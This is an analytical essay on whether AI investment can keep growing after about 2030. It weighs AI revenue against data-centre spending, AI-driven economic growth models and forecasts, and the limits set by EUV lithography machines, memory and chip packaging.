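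The industry needs much less revenue while spending is growing quickly, because most of its equipment is new and the older builds cost little. If spending has grown 1.7-fold a year, as the hyperscalers' capital expenditure has, and has just reached $1 trillion, payments on the previous five years' builds come to $350 billion. Covering them takes about $580 billion of revenue. If spending then stays at $1 trillion a year, the revenue needed rises almost fourfold over the next five years.

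Chatbots and coding agents have to bring in only part of that $580 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. At that share, they would need to cover $90–120 billion, or somewhat more now that their share has grown, which is roughly equal to their revenue of $130 billion. Most of the rest has to come from the advertising and cloud businesses of companies such as Google and Meta, which use AI to choose what people see in their feeds, and from many smaller users. Current spending is therefore better supported by income than a comparison of $1 trillion with $130 billion suggests, but it relies on businesses that have little to do with progress towards AGI.

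The same formula gives a rough test of OpenAI's plans. In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov used a cost of about $50 billion per gigawatt, including buildings. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, its data centres will have cost about $600 billion, and the yearly payments will be around $160 billion. OpenAI would need revenue of roughly $260 billion in 2028, more than five times what it earns now. Its revenue would have to almost triple each year, about as fast as it grew over the past year, but it didn't grow at all in October and November.

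If spending across the whole industry grew at the hyperscalers' rate of 70% a year, it would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $4.9 trillion in 2030. Holding it at that level afterwards would require revenue of almost $11 trillion a year, slightly more than the $10 trillion that Todd associates with near-AGI systems. Even 70% annual growth in spending would not keep compute growing at the recent pace of the leading companies. Epoch AI calculates that once these companies use most of the world's AI chips, fourfold annual growth in compute would require capital expenditure to more than double every year, which it considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

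### A useful product or a replacement for workers

A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* asked how much revenue would justify investment on this scale. Nesov replied that a technology giant selling something mildly useful to everyone in the world earns on the order of $100 billion a year. If AI improves little, the winning AI companies might stay at about that level for a while and would probably not get trillion-dollar budgets. If AI becomes much better, they could earn some portion of the global job market, which is worth tens of trillions of dollars a year.

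For the first case, Nesov imagined a steady state in which one AI company spends $200 billion every two years on 5 gigawatts of data centres, with $140 billion going to computing hardware and $60 billion to buildings, power and cooling. Its capacity might slowly reach 10 gigawatts in the 2030s, because the company could put new chips into old buildings. Five such companies would spend $500 billion a year in total, about half of what the industry spends now.

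At its average pace from July to October, Anthropic's revenue would pass Nesov's $100 billion around the end of January 2027. This wouldn't refute Nesov's argument, partly because AI has improved a lot since Nesov wrote in 2025. The $100 billion is also closer to the technology giants' profits than to their revenue. 80,000 Hours lists 2024 net income of $100 billion at Alphabet, $88 billion at Microsoft and $62 billion at Meta, while Amazon's cloud division alone now has annualized revenue of more than $180 billion. A merely useful product can therefore earn revenue well above $100 billion, but Anthropic and OpenAI are nowhere near $100 billion in annual profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating income in the third quarter was about $2.5 billion.

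Nesov's distinction between the two cases is more useful than the exact figure. The cases are far apart, and AI could fall between them, able to take over a tenth of white-collar work but not most of it. That work would be worth about $2.5 trillion a year at present wages, enough to pay for the trillion-dollar builds in the example if AI companies could charge the full value. They probably couldn't, because competitors would undercut them and customers would want to keep some of the savings.

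### Whether customers are getting their money's worth

AI revenue can only keep growing if the companies that buy AI profit from it. Sellers' figures show that use is spreading quickly. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to Ehsan. That number grew about 12.5-fold, almost the same as Anthropic's revenue, so new customers seem to explain more of the revenue growth than higher spending by each customer. Sellers will eventually run out of new companies to sign up. After that, revenue will rise only if existing customers spend more, and fees linked to usage can fall as fast as they rose.

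Evidence from buyers is less encouraging. In the consultancy McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. If AI were already replacing large amounts of paid work, that share should be rising. However, a company with a tiny gain counts the same as one with a huge gain. Profits may also understate the benefit. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs and competition then pushes down prices, customers gain but profits hardly change.

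These figures fit a market in which companies buy AI before they know what it will earn them. Many may find profitable uses later, as often happens with new technology, and customers who already benefit may be spending more. But revenue on the scale of the $2.2 trillion example would have to come from the savings or extra sales that AI brings to businesses across the economy. With the figure flat at 37%, there is no sign yet that more businesses are seeing such gains.

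Competition also limits how much AI companies earn from greater use. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so price cuts removed only about a tenth of what the increase would have been. OpenAI regained momentum during the same period, partly through aggressive price cuts. If models become harder to tell apart, price cuts may take a larger share of revenue growth, and AI could become more useful every year without bringing in much more money.

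### Growth in spending without AGI

Investors already seem to expect much slower growth than Todd's trend. The financial data company PitchBook (2026) estimated that a $965 billion valuation for Anthropic requires revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. The price range for Anthropic's shares implies a similar valuation. To reach that revenue, Anthropic would have to grow 1.5- to 1.6-fold a year from its October level, whereas its revenue grew more than tenfold in the past year.

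The table applies the earlier assumptions to different levels at which yearly AI revenue might settle. Revenue includes the extra income AI brings to businesses such as advertising. The last column compares each revenue level with the $25 trillion for white-collar labour.

| Yearly AI revenue | Yearly spending on data centres it could sustain | Share of white-collar wages |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $230 billion | 2% |
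| $1 trillion | $450 billion | 4% |
| $2.2 trillion | $1 trillion | 9% |
| $5 trillion | $2.3 trillion | 20% |
| $10 trillion | $4.5 trillion | 40% |

Suppose AI remains a tool that makes white-collar workers 20% more productive. The gain would be worth about $5 trillion a year, and if AI companies captured half of it, they could sustain spending of about $1.1 trillion a year, slightly more than today. With a 40% productivity gain, they could sustain $2.3 trillion. If spending is $1 trillion in 2027 and reaches one of these levels by 2037, it grows by between 1% and 9% a year. Nesov assumes that spending grows by 10% a year in the long run, just above this range.

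Growth could stay well above 9% for another two or three years, because companies have already signed contracts and the payments for a rapid expansion come late. Spending might then exceed what revenue can sustain and have to fall, possibly in a crash. It could also settle below today's level from the start. If AI revenue levels off at $1 trillion, almost eight times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now, it can sustain less than half of current spending. Faster economic growth would raise all of these limits, but AI that is only a useful tool might not cause it.

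AI revenue could plausibly keep investment near its present level through the 2030s, and perhaps double it. It is unlikely to keep investment growing by 70% a year unless AI takes over a large share of paid work. Otherwise, most of the growth in compute would have to come from cheaper computing.

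## Could AI-driven economic growth lift the ceiling on spending?

Spending on compute is part of world output, so it cannot outgrow the economy forever. Supporters of the taper objection can answer that AI may speed up economic growth. Whether this helps their case depends on how much growth AI can add before it becomes AGI.

### A fivefold gain, available once

Three factors determine how fast purchases of compute grow:

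growth in compute = growth in its share of output × growth in output × growth in price-performance.

If compute's share of world output can rise from almost 1% today to 5%, that allows a one-time fivefold increase in spending. At the hyperscalers' recent growth rate of 70% a year, spending would reach that limit in a little over three years. Raising the limit to 10% would add less than a year and a half.

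After that, spending grows only as fast as output. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) forecasts world growth of 3.2% in 2027. At that rate, if price-performance keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, compute would grow 1.44-fold a year, barely faster than if spending were flat. If companies instead spread the fivefold rise in the share over ten years, compute could grow 1.7-fold a year during that decade before slowing to the same 1.44-fold.

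Nobody knows where the limit on AI spending lies. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that AI investment was about 0.8% of US output in early 2026. Computing infrastructure as a whole was about 1.5%, twice its average share in 2015–2022. A much higher share would divert a lot of money from other uses. Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, whose work appears in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, estimate that the five largest cloud companies will spend $1.09 trillion in 2027, equal to about 19% of US private fixed investment.

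If spending on compute stayed a fixed share of world output, output would have to more than double every year for compute to keep growing threefold a year. Even twofold growth in compute would require output to grow by 43% a year.

### A model in which the economy pays for AGI

Epoch AI has built an economic model in which AI can cause very rapid growth. The paper *GATE* (2025) describes the model, whose name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. It works as a loop:

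1. An imaginary planner, who wants to maximise households' consumption over time, divides each year's output between consumption, computing hardware, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital such as machinery.
2. Spending on hardware adds to the compute stock, and research makes chips and algorithms more efficient. Research has diminishing returns, and building quickly costs extra. Together these determine the amount of effective compute.
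3. The planner uses part of the effective compute to train AI. Above a starting threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute raises the share of work tasks that AI can do by the same amount, until AI can do them all.
4. The rest of the compute runs "digital workers" on those tasks. Digital and human workers, capital and natural resources together produce the economy's output.
5. Higher output leaves more to invest, and the loop starts again.

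Tasks that AI cannot do limit the gains from automating others, as when a factory designs products faster than it can assemble them. In the model, the parameter ρ sets the strength of this bottleneck, and its default value is −0.65. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a fraction *f* of tasks and the people who did them move to the remaining ones. The model's formula implies that the economy's effective labour then rises by a factor of (1 − *f*)^(1/ρ − 1). That is about 2.5-fold if 30% of tasks are automated and 5.8-fold if half are. Partial automation can therefore have large effects even when the bottleneck is fairly strong.

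In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that economic growth in their default simulation can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do 50–70% of them. In the simulation, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 would have been $25 trillion. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so getting AI that could do all their work six months sooner would be worth up to $25 trillion. The simulated planner therefore spends heavily long before AI produces much.

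Epoch AI doubts this result. Its documentation describes the model's numbers as conditional on its assumptions, not as forecasts. *GATE* (2025), its announcement of the model, gives the immediate jump in investment as an example of an unrealistic prediction. In the model, software alone can replace all human labour, though real physical work would also need robots. The model also leaves out most of the delays in building data centres and chip factories. By default, its planner knows in advance how much compute automation will take, whereas real investors have to guess. Epoch AI recalls that investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

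Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model more realistic by assuming that AI developers capture little of the value of their research, and that investors see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. These changes cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above what companies actually spend. They could not identify the main reason for the gap, though they suggested regulation, taxes on AI profits and the unknown cost of automating physical work. They still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The result is weak evidence about future budgets, because a model that overstates present spending more than tenfold probably leaves out something that will also matter in the 2030s.

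The model assumes that enough compute eventually automates everything, which is its most important assumption for the taper objection. Users can set the model's investors to doubt this, but those investors always turn out to be wrong. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the model produces AGI in 2034 with median settings. The model can show how investment might grow on the way to AGI, but it has no scenario in which AI never reaches it.

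### What economists expect

Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The economist Daron Acemoglu, near the low end, expects AI to raise US productivity by only 0.71% in total over ten years. He argues that AI learns tasks with a clear measure of success but struggles with work that depends on context, such as nursing or teaching. OECD economists expect about half a point a year because regulation and legal liability slow adoption. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two higher estimates from 2023: 1.5 extra points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

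The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that included 69 leading economists, found a median forecast of 2.5% annual US growth, half a point above the usual official baseline. It also covered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, and their median forecast for growth in 2050 under it was 3.5%. If they are right, even AI close to AGI would hardly lift the ceiling on compute spending. Some of them expected shortages of chips and power to hold the economy back, which would make slow compute growth a cause of slow economic growth as well as a result. But the survey closed in February 2026, before that year's later models, and the economists were very uncertain, with an 80% range of 1%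 to 7% for growth in 2050 under rapid progress.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the consequences of three assumptions about AI, without estimating how likely each is. US growth in 2030 reaches 2.4% in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one, and 15.4% in the extreme one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics and some of the ways automation and research speed each other up.

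The table shows how fast compute would grow if the whole world's economy grew at each of these rates, compute's share of output stayed fixed, and price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year. The 5.3% forecast comes from Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

| Estimate | Economic growth a year | Compute growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| US, economists' median forecast (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2.5% | 1.44-fold |
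| US in 2050 after rapid AI progress, economists (Forecasting Research Institute) | 3.5% | 1.45-fold |
| US in 2050 after rapid AI progress, AI experts (Morningstar) | 5.3% | 1.47-fold |
| US in 2030, substantial scenario (Korinek and colleagues) | 5.4% | 1.48-fold |
| World when AI can do 40% of tasks, with added frictions (Potlogea and Ho) | 12% | 1.57-fold |
| US in 2030, extreme scenario (Korinek and colleagues) | 15.4% | 1.62-fold |
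| Threshold for explosive growth (Potlogea and Ho) | 30% | 1.82-fold |

A few extra points of economic growth would add little to compute growth, because price-performance already improves by 40% a year. Even if economic growth were explosive, compute would grow much more slowly than it has recently, unless the economic growth also made chips improve faster.

The Wachters work in the opposite direction. They assume that AI companies are investing rationally and calculate how large a boom the companies must expect. Windfall Trust reports that this implies US output in 2030 will be 5 to 58 percentage points higher. The estimate can't support the taper objection, because the Wachters infer the boom from the same spending it is supposed to justify. If the companies are overbuilding, the estimate is too high.

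### Robots that build robots

Nesov's *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes how growth could return after the slowdown expected from about 2032. Nesov assumes that between 2028 and 2032 AI learns to build its own successors without human help. This AGI reasons far faster than people but learns slowly, because it gains a deep new skill only when it trains the next model, which takes weeks or months. Speeding this up a thousandfold would take a thousand times as much compute, which human industry could not supply. Nesov expects the largest model of 2031 to need 10 gigawatts of chips for pretraining. A thousand times that is 10,000 gigawatts, about 27 times the world AI capacity that Europe 2031 forecasts for that year.

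Robots provide the extra industry. AI makes them useful for most kinds of work by 2030–2034, and manufacturers then spend three to five years converting factories to produce them, much as the chip industry reorganised after ChatGPT. By 2034–2039, robot production is as large as today's car industry, and AI-directed robots can build more robots, factories and chips without waiting for human labour. If this industry doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold (2¹⁰) in ten years, and compute would have grown a thousandfold by 2044–2050.

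Nesov offers this as an upper limit on how long superintelligence could take, and thinks a breakthrough could bring it much sooner. The one-year doubling time is an assumption. If doubling took two years, the thousandfold increase would arrive in 2054–2059.

Several commenters on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* thought the timetable was too slow. One expected investors and governments to start mass-producing robots before they were profitable, as happened with data centres. Another pointed to optimistic projections of a $2.5 trillion robot industry by 2035. Nesov replied that this was not far from the post's own dates, since the car industry earns $2–3 trillion a year. Others thought progress would need less compute because researchers would soon find a way for models to learn continuously, or because AI would find much more efficient ways to pretrain models. Nesov answered that continuous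 learning is an old problem that could plausibly remain unsolved after another 15 years of work, and that better research ideas help little if AI can absorb them only by training a new model.

The robots may also come later, or not at all. Supersonic air travel and nuclear-powered civilian ships attracted investment too, and then failed commercially. A commenter argued that gears strong enough for humanoid robots to lift heavy objects are expensive, while cheap gears are too weak. About 85% of humanoid robots are sold in China, where education and research account for three-quarters of demand, so their usefulness in ordinary work is still unproven. But factory robots don't have to look human, and Nesov's dates leave almost a decade to develop better gears. Regulation may be a more serious obstacle. A commenter who found the reasoning sound added that it holds only if governments let the robot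 industry keep doubling.

Even if the scenario is right, compute growth drops in the early 2030s and speeds up again when the robot industry starts growing rapidly, rather than tapering gradually.

### Why fast growth grants half of the argument

AI would have to transform the economy before economic growth could keep compute growing near its recent pace. If compute spending stayed a fixed share of the economy, twofold compute growth would require 43% economic growth, and in Epoch AI's model even 30% growth requires AI that can do at least half of all tasks. The robots in Nesov's scenario would also require AGI first. If growth like this begins by the early 2030s, the first half of the scaling-window argument will have been correct, because AGI or something close to it will have arrived while compute was growing unusually fast.

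The taper objection has to hold in futures where AGI has not arrived by 2030. Those futures probably lack both AI capable of driving an economic boom and very high AI revenue. A possible exception is AI that does a large share of all work but still falls short of AGI, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. But AI that took over almost half of cognitive work by 2030 would already be transformative, and it would probably not stay at that level for long.

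### Slightly faster growth without AGI

The circularity does not apply if AI adds only a percentage point or two to yearly economic growth, roughly the range of the two estimates from 2023, because a useful but limited AI could do that. But the direct effect on compute would be small. If world economic growth rose from 3% to 4% or 5% a year, then after a decade companies could buy 10–21% more compute each year than they otherwise would. If compute grows 1.44-fold a year, that is about six months' growth or less.

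The larger effect is that a more productive economy could justify spending a higher share of output on compute. Suppose world output is $110 trillion in 2027 and would otherwise grow 3% a year. An extra percentage point of growth each year would make output $15 trillion larger in 2037, and two extra points would make it $31 trillion larger. The table assumes that AI companies capture a quarter or half of this gain as revenue, that every $2.2 trillion of revenue supports $1 trillion of data centre spending, and that this spending starts at $1 trillion in 2027.

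| Extra growth from AI | Share of the gain captured | Sustainable yearly spending in 2037 | Average compute growth a year, 2027–2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | a quarter | $1.7 trillion | 1.48-fold |
| 1 point | half | $3.4 trillion | 1.58-fold |
| 2 points | a quarter | $3.6 trillion | 1.59-fold |
| 2 points | half | $7.1 trillion | 1.70-fold |

This is the best case economic growth offers for the taper objection. It would pay for compute to grow about 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year for a decade, which is close to what most forecasters expect after the slowdown and far below the recent pace. Only the last row comes near the 5% limit, with spending at 4% of world output. The two-point rows are also the least certain to involve AI short of AGI, because a gain of $31 trillion is almost as much as all white-collar workers would earn in 2037 if Todd's $25 trillion grew with the economy.

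The money would also arrive late. If AI started adding one percentage point to annual growth in 2027 and AI companies captured half of the gain, the extra output would sustain only about $800 billion of spending in 2030, less than the industry spends now. Some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey noted that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity. Investors would have to keep paying for new data centres through the early 2030s, before most of the gains had appeared.

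## How fast can chip, packaging and memory production expand after 2030?

Even if investors keep funding data centres into the 2030s, those data centres can install only as many chips as factories make. Chip factories take years to build, so decisions companies make between 2026 and 2028 will largely determine how many chips the world can produce in 2030. Growth after that depends most on ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns.

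### From wafer to finished chip

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Its processor is made on a silicon wafer in a nearly dust-free clean room. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine light onto it through a stencil called a mask, and then add or remove material to form the pattern. A wafer made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process goes through about 70 rounds of this. About 20 of them need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light because the patterns are too fine for ordinary lithography machines.

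Separate factories make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The main producers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The last step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor dies and memory stacks into one accelerator.

In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described the state of each stage of production and said the shortage moves from one stage to another as suppliers catch up.

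| Stage | Position in 2026 | Time needed to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Limited AI chips a few years ago, but no longer the main constraint | Less than for a chip factory |
| Clean rooms | The tightest constraint on chipmaking in 2026 and 2027 | 2–3 years for a processor factory |
| Memory | Scarce, with prices about three times those of a year earlier | 2 years for a factory, so little new space before late 2027 |
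| EUV machines | Likely to become the tightest constraint by 2028 or 2029 | Depends on ASML and its specialised suppliers |

A data centre, by comparison, takes less than a year to build, and Amazon has built some in eight months.

Packaging is less likely than chip or memory production to hold back growth in the 2030s. It is much simpler than making the chips, and suppliers overcame the earlier shortage fairly quickly. But demand for packaging will grow faster than the number of accelerators, because designers are joining more dies in each package. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have two, and its planned Rubin Ultra has four. Larger packages are also harder to cool and to supply with data.

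### How many EUV machines a gigawatt takes

Patel estimated how many EUV machines it takes to make the chips for one gigawatt of data centres, based on Rubin, the Nvidia chip generation due in late 2026. A gigawatt of Rubin systems requires about 55,000 wafers made with the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 with the older 5-nanometre process, and 170,000 of memory. At 20 EUV exposures each, the 3-nanometre wafers need 1.1 million exposures. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.

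An EUV machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the number of machines needed is therefore

2,000,000 / (75 × 0.9 × 8,760) ≈ 3.4,

which Patel rounds to 3.5. So 3.5 machines running all year can make enough chips for one new gigawatt every year.

In March, Patel estimated that 250–300 machines were already in use. ASML was making about 70 a year, and Patel expected it to make 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by the end of the decade, even if its suppliers expanded very aggressively. That would bring the total to about 700 machines by the end of 2030. If all of them made AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts' worth a year. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a gigawatt a week by then, about a quarter of that capacity.

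ASML has since raised its plans. In April it intended to deliver at least 60 standard EUV machines in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In July ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65, planned to add 30% for 2027, and was studying another 30% for 2028. Those increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML could reach Patel's figure for the end of the decade two years early.

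ASML may expand production further. In October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the supply planned for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that the company was looking for ways to add more, especially from 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) adds that ASML started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September. JPMorgan analysts who met ASML's finance chief reported that the company was looking into making more than 110 EUV machines in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*. ASML has not committed to any of these figures for 2028.

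Even so, the larger plan raises the number of machines in 2030 only slightly. Starting from 275 machines at the beginning of 2026, and assuming none retire, deliveries of 65, 85 and 110 bring the total to 535 at the end of 2028. If ASML then makes 110 a year, the world will have 755 machines at the end of 2030, 8% more than Patel estimated. Most of the machines that will make chips in 2030 are already in use or on order, so faster expansion matters mainly after 2030.

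### The Europe 2031 ceiling

The Europe 2031 forecast uses Patel's figure of 700 machines but assumes the world will have them by 2031. It calculates that they could make 780–870 gigawatts of AI compute. That total covers everything the machines could produce from 2026 onwards, so it isn't directly comparable to Patel's 200 gigawatts, which is for one year.

The two estimates are consistent. If the number of machines rises in a straight line from 275 at the start of 2026 to 700 at the end of 2031, they provide about 2,900 machine-years of work. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that is enough for about 840 gigawatts.

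Europe 2031 assumes that perhaps half of this capacity goes to AI, which lowers the ceiling to 390–430 gigawatts. Its forecast of 373 gigawatts in 2031 includes the 30 that existed at the start of 2026, so factories must supply about 340 new gigawatts, plus replacements for any chips that retire. If ASML follows its newer plan and then produces a steady 110 machines a year after 2028, half of the EUV capacity would yield about 470 gigawatts over the same six years. EUV capacity would therefore somewhat exceed what the forecast requires, although shortages of memory or clean rooms could eliminate that margin.

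### The gain from displacing phones and computers

TSMC has shifted much of its most advanced capacity from phone chips to AI chips. A LessWrong commenter estimated AI chips' share of that capacity at 5–10% in 2025, and 80,000 Hours put it at around half in October 2026. A shift of that size increases AI chip output five- to tenfold without new factories, though the two estimates may define "most advanced" differently.

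Patel's ratio implies that the roughly 310 EUV machines in use on average this year could support about 89 gigawatts of AI capacity if they made only AI chips. Europe 2031's figures imply that the world will add about 36 gigawatts in 2026. This puts AI's share of the world's EUV capacity at very roughly 40%, close to Todd's estimate of half.

From a share of 40–50%, AI can grow at most another 2- to 2.5-fold by displacing other products. Patel thinks the shift is already almost over, since Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. Patel's interviewer cited SemiAnalysis figures showing that Nvidia alone would have roughly 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. AI still has some room to displace other products on the newest lines, because Apple is moving its phone chips to a 2-nanometre process that AI chips have yet to adopt.

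AI chips are unlikely to take all of TSMC's capacity. TSMC prefers to supply makers of ordinary server processors before filling all its orders for AI chips, because it expects demand for server processors to be steadier. AI data centres also need many of those processors.

If AI's share of EUV capacity rises to 80% by 2030, factories with about 700 machines in use on average that year could make 160 gigawatts of AI chips, up from 36 in 2026. Output would grow about 1.45-fold a year, before any improvement in the chips. Once AI's share stops rising, its output can grow only as fast as total production, perhaps 1.2-fold a year, so growth would slow noticeably even if every supplier kept expanding at the same pace.

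### Memory has more left to take, at a worse rate

Consumer devices still account for more than half of memory demand, so AI could displace more of that demand. Patel expects this to happen through higher memory prices. An iPhone has about 12 gigabytes of working memory, which used to cost Apple around $50 and now costs about $150. Makers of cheap phones have thinner margins and fewer long-term contracts, so they are cutting production. SemiAnalysis projected that smartphone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026, and to 500–600 million in 2027.

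A wafer of high-bandwidth memory, however, holds only a quarter to a third as much data as a wafer of ordinary memory. If manufacturers moved a quarter of the world's memory output away from consumer devices, the same wafers would provide high-bandwidth memory equal to only 6–8% of world output. The cuts also free less memory per phone because they fall mainly on cheap phones, which contain less memory than expensive ones.

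Accelerators can't easily switch to ordinary memory. A processor has limited space along its edges for connections, and the amount of data that passes through that space matters most. One stack of the high-bandwidth memory used in Rubin transfers about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory along the same length of edge transfers 64–128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Patel acknowledges that AI companies could offer slower, cheaper models that use hardware more efficiently, but thinks customers mostly want fast ones.

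New memory factories should ease the shortage from 2028. In the meantime, Micron has bought a factory from a Taiwanese maker of older chips, while SK Hynix and Samsung are increasing production at existing sites. But memory production also needs EUV machines and accounts for about 40% of the exposures in Patel's calculation, so expanding it faster will increase competition with processor production for the same machines.

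A new memory design called 3D DRAM could reduce that competition. It stacks memory cells in vertical layers, so each EUV exposure would produce much more memory. Manufacturers plan to start building it by the end of the decade or early in the next. If it halved the exposures that memory needs, a gigawatt would require about a fifth fewer EUV machines. But factories would first have to replace much of their other equipment, and the gain would come only once.

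### Is 20% growth a year realistic?

Todd's estimate that chip production will grow 20% a year from 2029 assumes that ASML is already working at full capacity. This is slightly below the growth ASML is already planning. Production depends on the whole fleet of machines in use, which under ASML's 2026 plans grows by 24% in 2026, 25% in 2027 and 26% in 2028.

Later growth depends on whether ASML keeps raising its output. The table starts from 535 machines at the end of 2028 and an output of 110 a year. The last column uses Patel's ratio and assumes AI gets half of the capacity.

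| Growth in ASML's yearly output after 2028 | Fleet growth in 2029 | Fleet growth in 2035 | Machines at the end of 2035 | AI gigawatts a year they could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 9% | 1,305 | 186 |
| 10% a year | 23% | 15% | 1,683 | 240 |
| 20% a year | 25% | 21% | 2,240 | 320 |
| 30% a year | 27% | 29% | 3,049 | 436 |

If ASML holds its output at 110 machines a year, chip production can still grow about 20% in 2029, but growth falls to less than half that rate by 2035. For the fleet to grow an average of 20% a year until 2035, ASML's output has to rise about 15% a year, to 290 machines in 2035, 4.5 times as many as in 2026.

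These figures partly support the taper objection. EUV machines accumulate just as AI chips do, so chip production keeps rising for years after ASML stops expanding, and the slowdown would be gradual. But steady exponential growth requires ASML's output to grow exponentially too, and nobody has yet published plans that go beyond 2028.

The table assumes that EUV machines don't improve, but ASML keeps making them faster. Patel says that their capabilities have more than doubled since the first models, and that ASML is working to raise the power of their light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. If the machines delivered from 2029 exposed 50% more wafers than older ones, 110 of them would expand capacity by 31% that year instead of 21%. However, as Nesov notes, newer processes will need more exposures per wafer, which reduces the number of wafers each machine can process. The two effects may roughly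 cancel out, in which case the number of machines is a fair guide to the number of wafers.

Todd's 20% therefore looks reasonable for the first years after 2028, and perhaps slightly low. By the mid-2030s, it would require ASML to be much larger than now planned. Expansion could also exceed 20%. Patel's forecast for the end of the decade supposedly allowed for very aggressive expansion, yet ASML's own plans exceeded it within four months.

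### Why suppliers expand cautiously

Chip suppliers have been through many booms that ended in gluts. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. In 2024 SemiAnalysis argued that AI models that reason at length would need far more memory, but by Patel's account it took another year for prices to reflect this. Memory makers then waited three to six months to start building factories, which take two years to complete. New supply therefore lagged the foreseeable need by more than three years.

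Caution also builds up along the supply chain. Patel says that when OpenAI or Anthropic wants a certain number of chips, Nvidia plans for slightly fewer, and its suppliers plan for fewer still, sometimes only half. Each company fears being left with idle equipment if orders fall. The fear is reasonable, because data-centre spending could fall if AI revenue disappoints.

Skills and parts also limit growth at ASML. An EUV machine has four main modules: a light source from San Diego, a stage from Connecticut that moves the mask, and a wafer stage and optics from Europe. The source fires a laser three times at each droplet of tin to make it give off EUV light. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that guide this light, about 18 per machine, and coats each with many extremely thin layers. A flaw in a layer or a slight error in curvature ruins the mirror.

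Building 110 machines takes about 2,000 of these mirrors a year, too few for ordinary mass production. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss work on them, all highly specialised, so Zeiss cannot quickly train many more. ASML's supply chain includes more than 10,000 suppliers. After testing a finished machine in the Netherlands, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it, which takes many months.

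ASML's expansion to 2028 may be easier than later ones. Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that the company intends to achieve it within existing buildings and without new clean rooms. Later increases will probably depend more on new sites, such as the Eindhoven campus, and on equally large expansions at Zeiss and other suppliers.

### What prepayments and higher prices could change

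Customers can take on some of the suppliers' risk by ordering early. Nvidia secured much of TSMC's capacity by placing non-cancelable orders before its rivals did, possibly with deposits. Patel says Google asked TSMC for more TPU production only after agreeing to supply Anthropic, and TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026 and told it to wait until 2027 for the rest. Nvidia has also been negotiating three-year contracts with memory makers.

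Xinhua reports that some of ASML's customers now want to order machines for 2029 and even 2030. Such orders would let ASML and Zeiss hire and build for the early 2030s without guessing at demand. Patel imagined an investor going further by paying ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines two years later, then reselling that right. Patel doubted ASML would agree, though such an offer might at least persuade it that demand was real.

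Buyers could easily afford to pay more for EUV machines. Each machine costs $300–400 million, so the 3.5 needed to make a gigawatt's worth of chips each year cost about $1.2 billion, while a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. The machines work for a decade or more, so spread over ten years of production, they account for only about $120 million of the cost of each gigawatt. Doubling their price would therefore make a data centre about a quarter of a percent more expensive.

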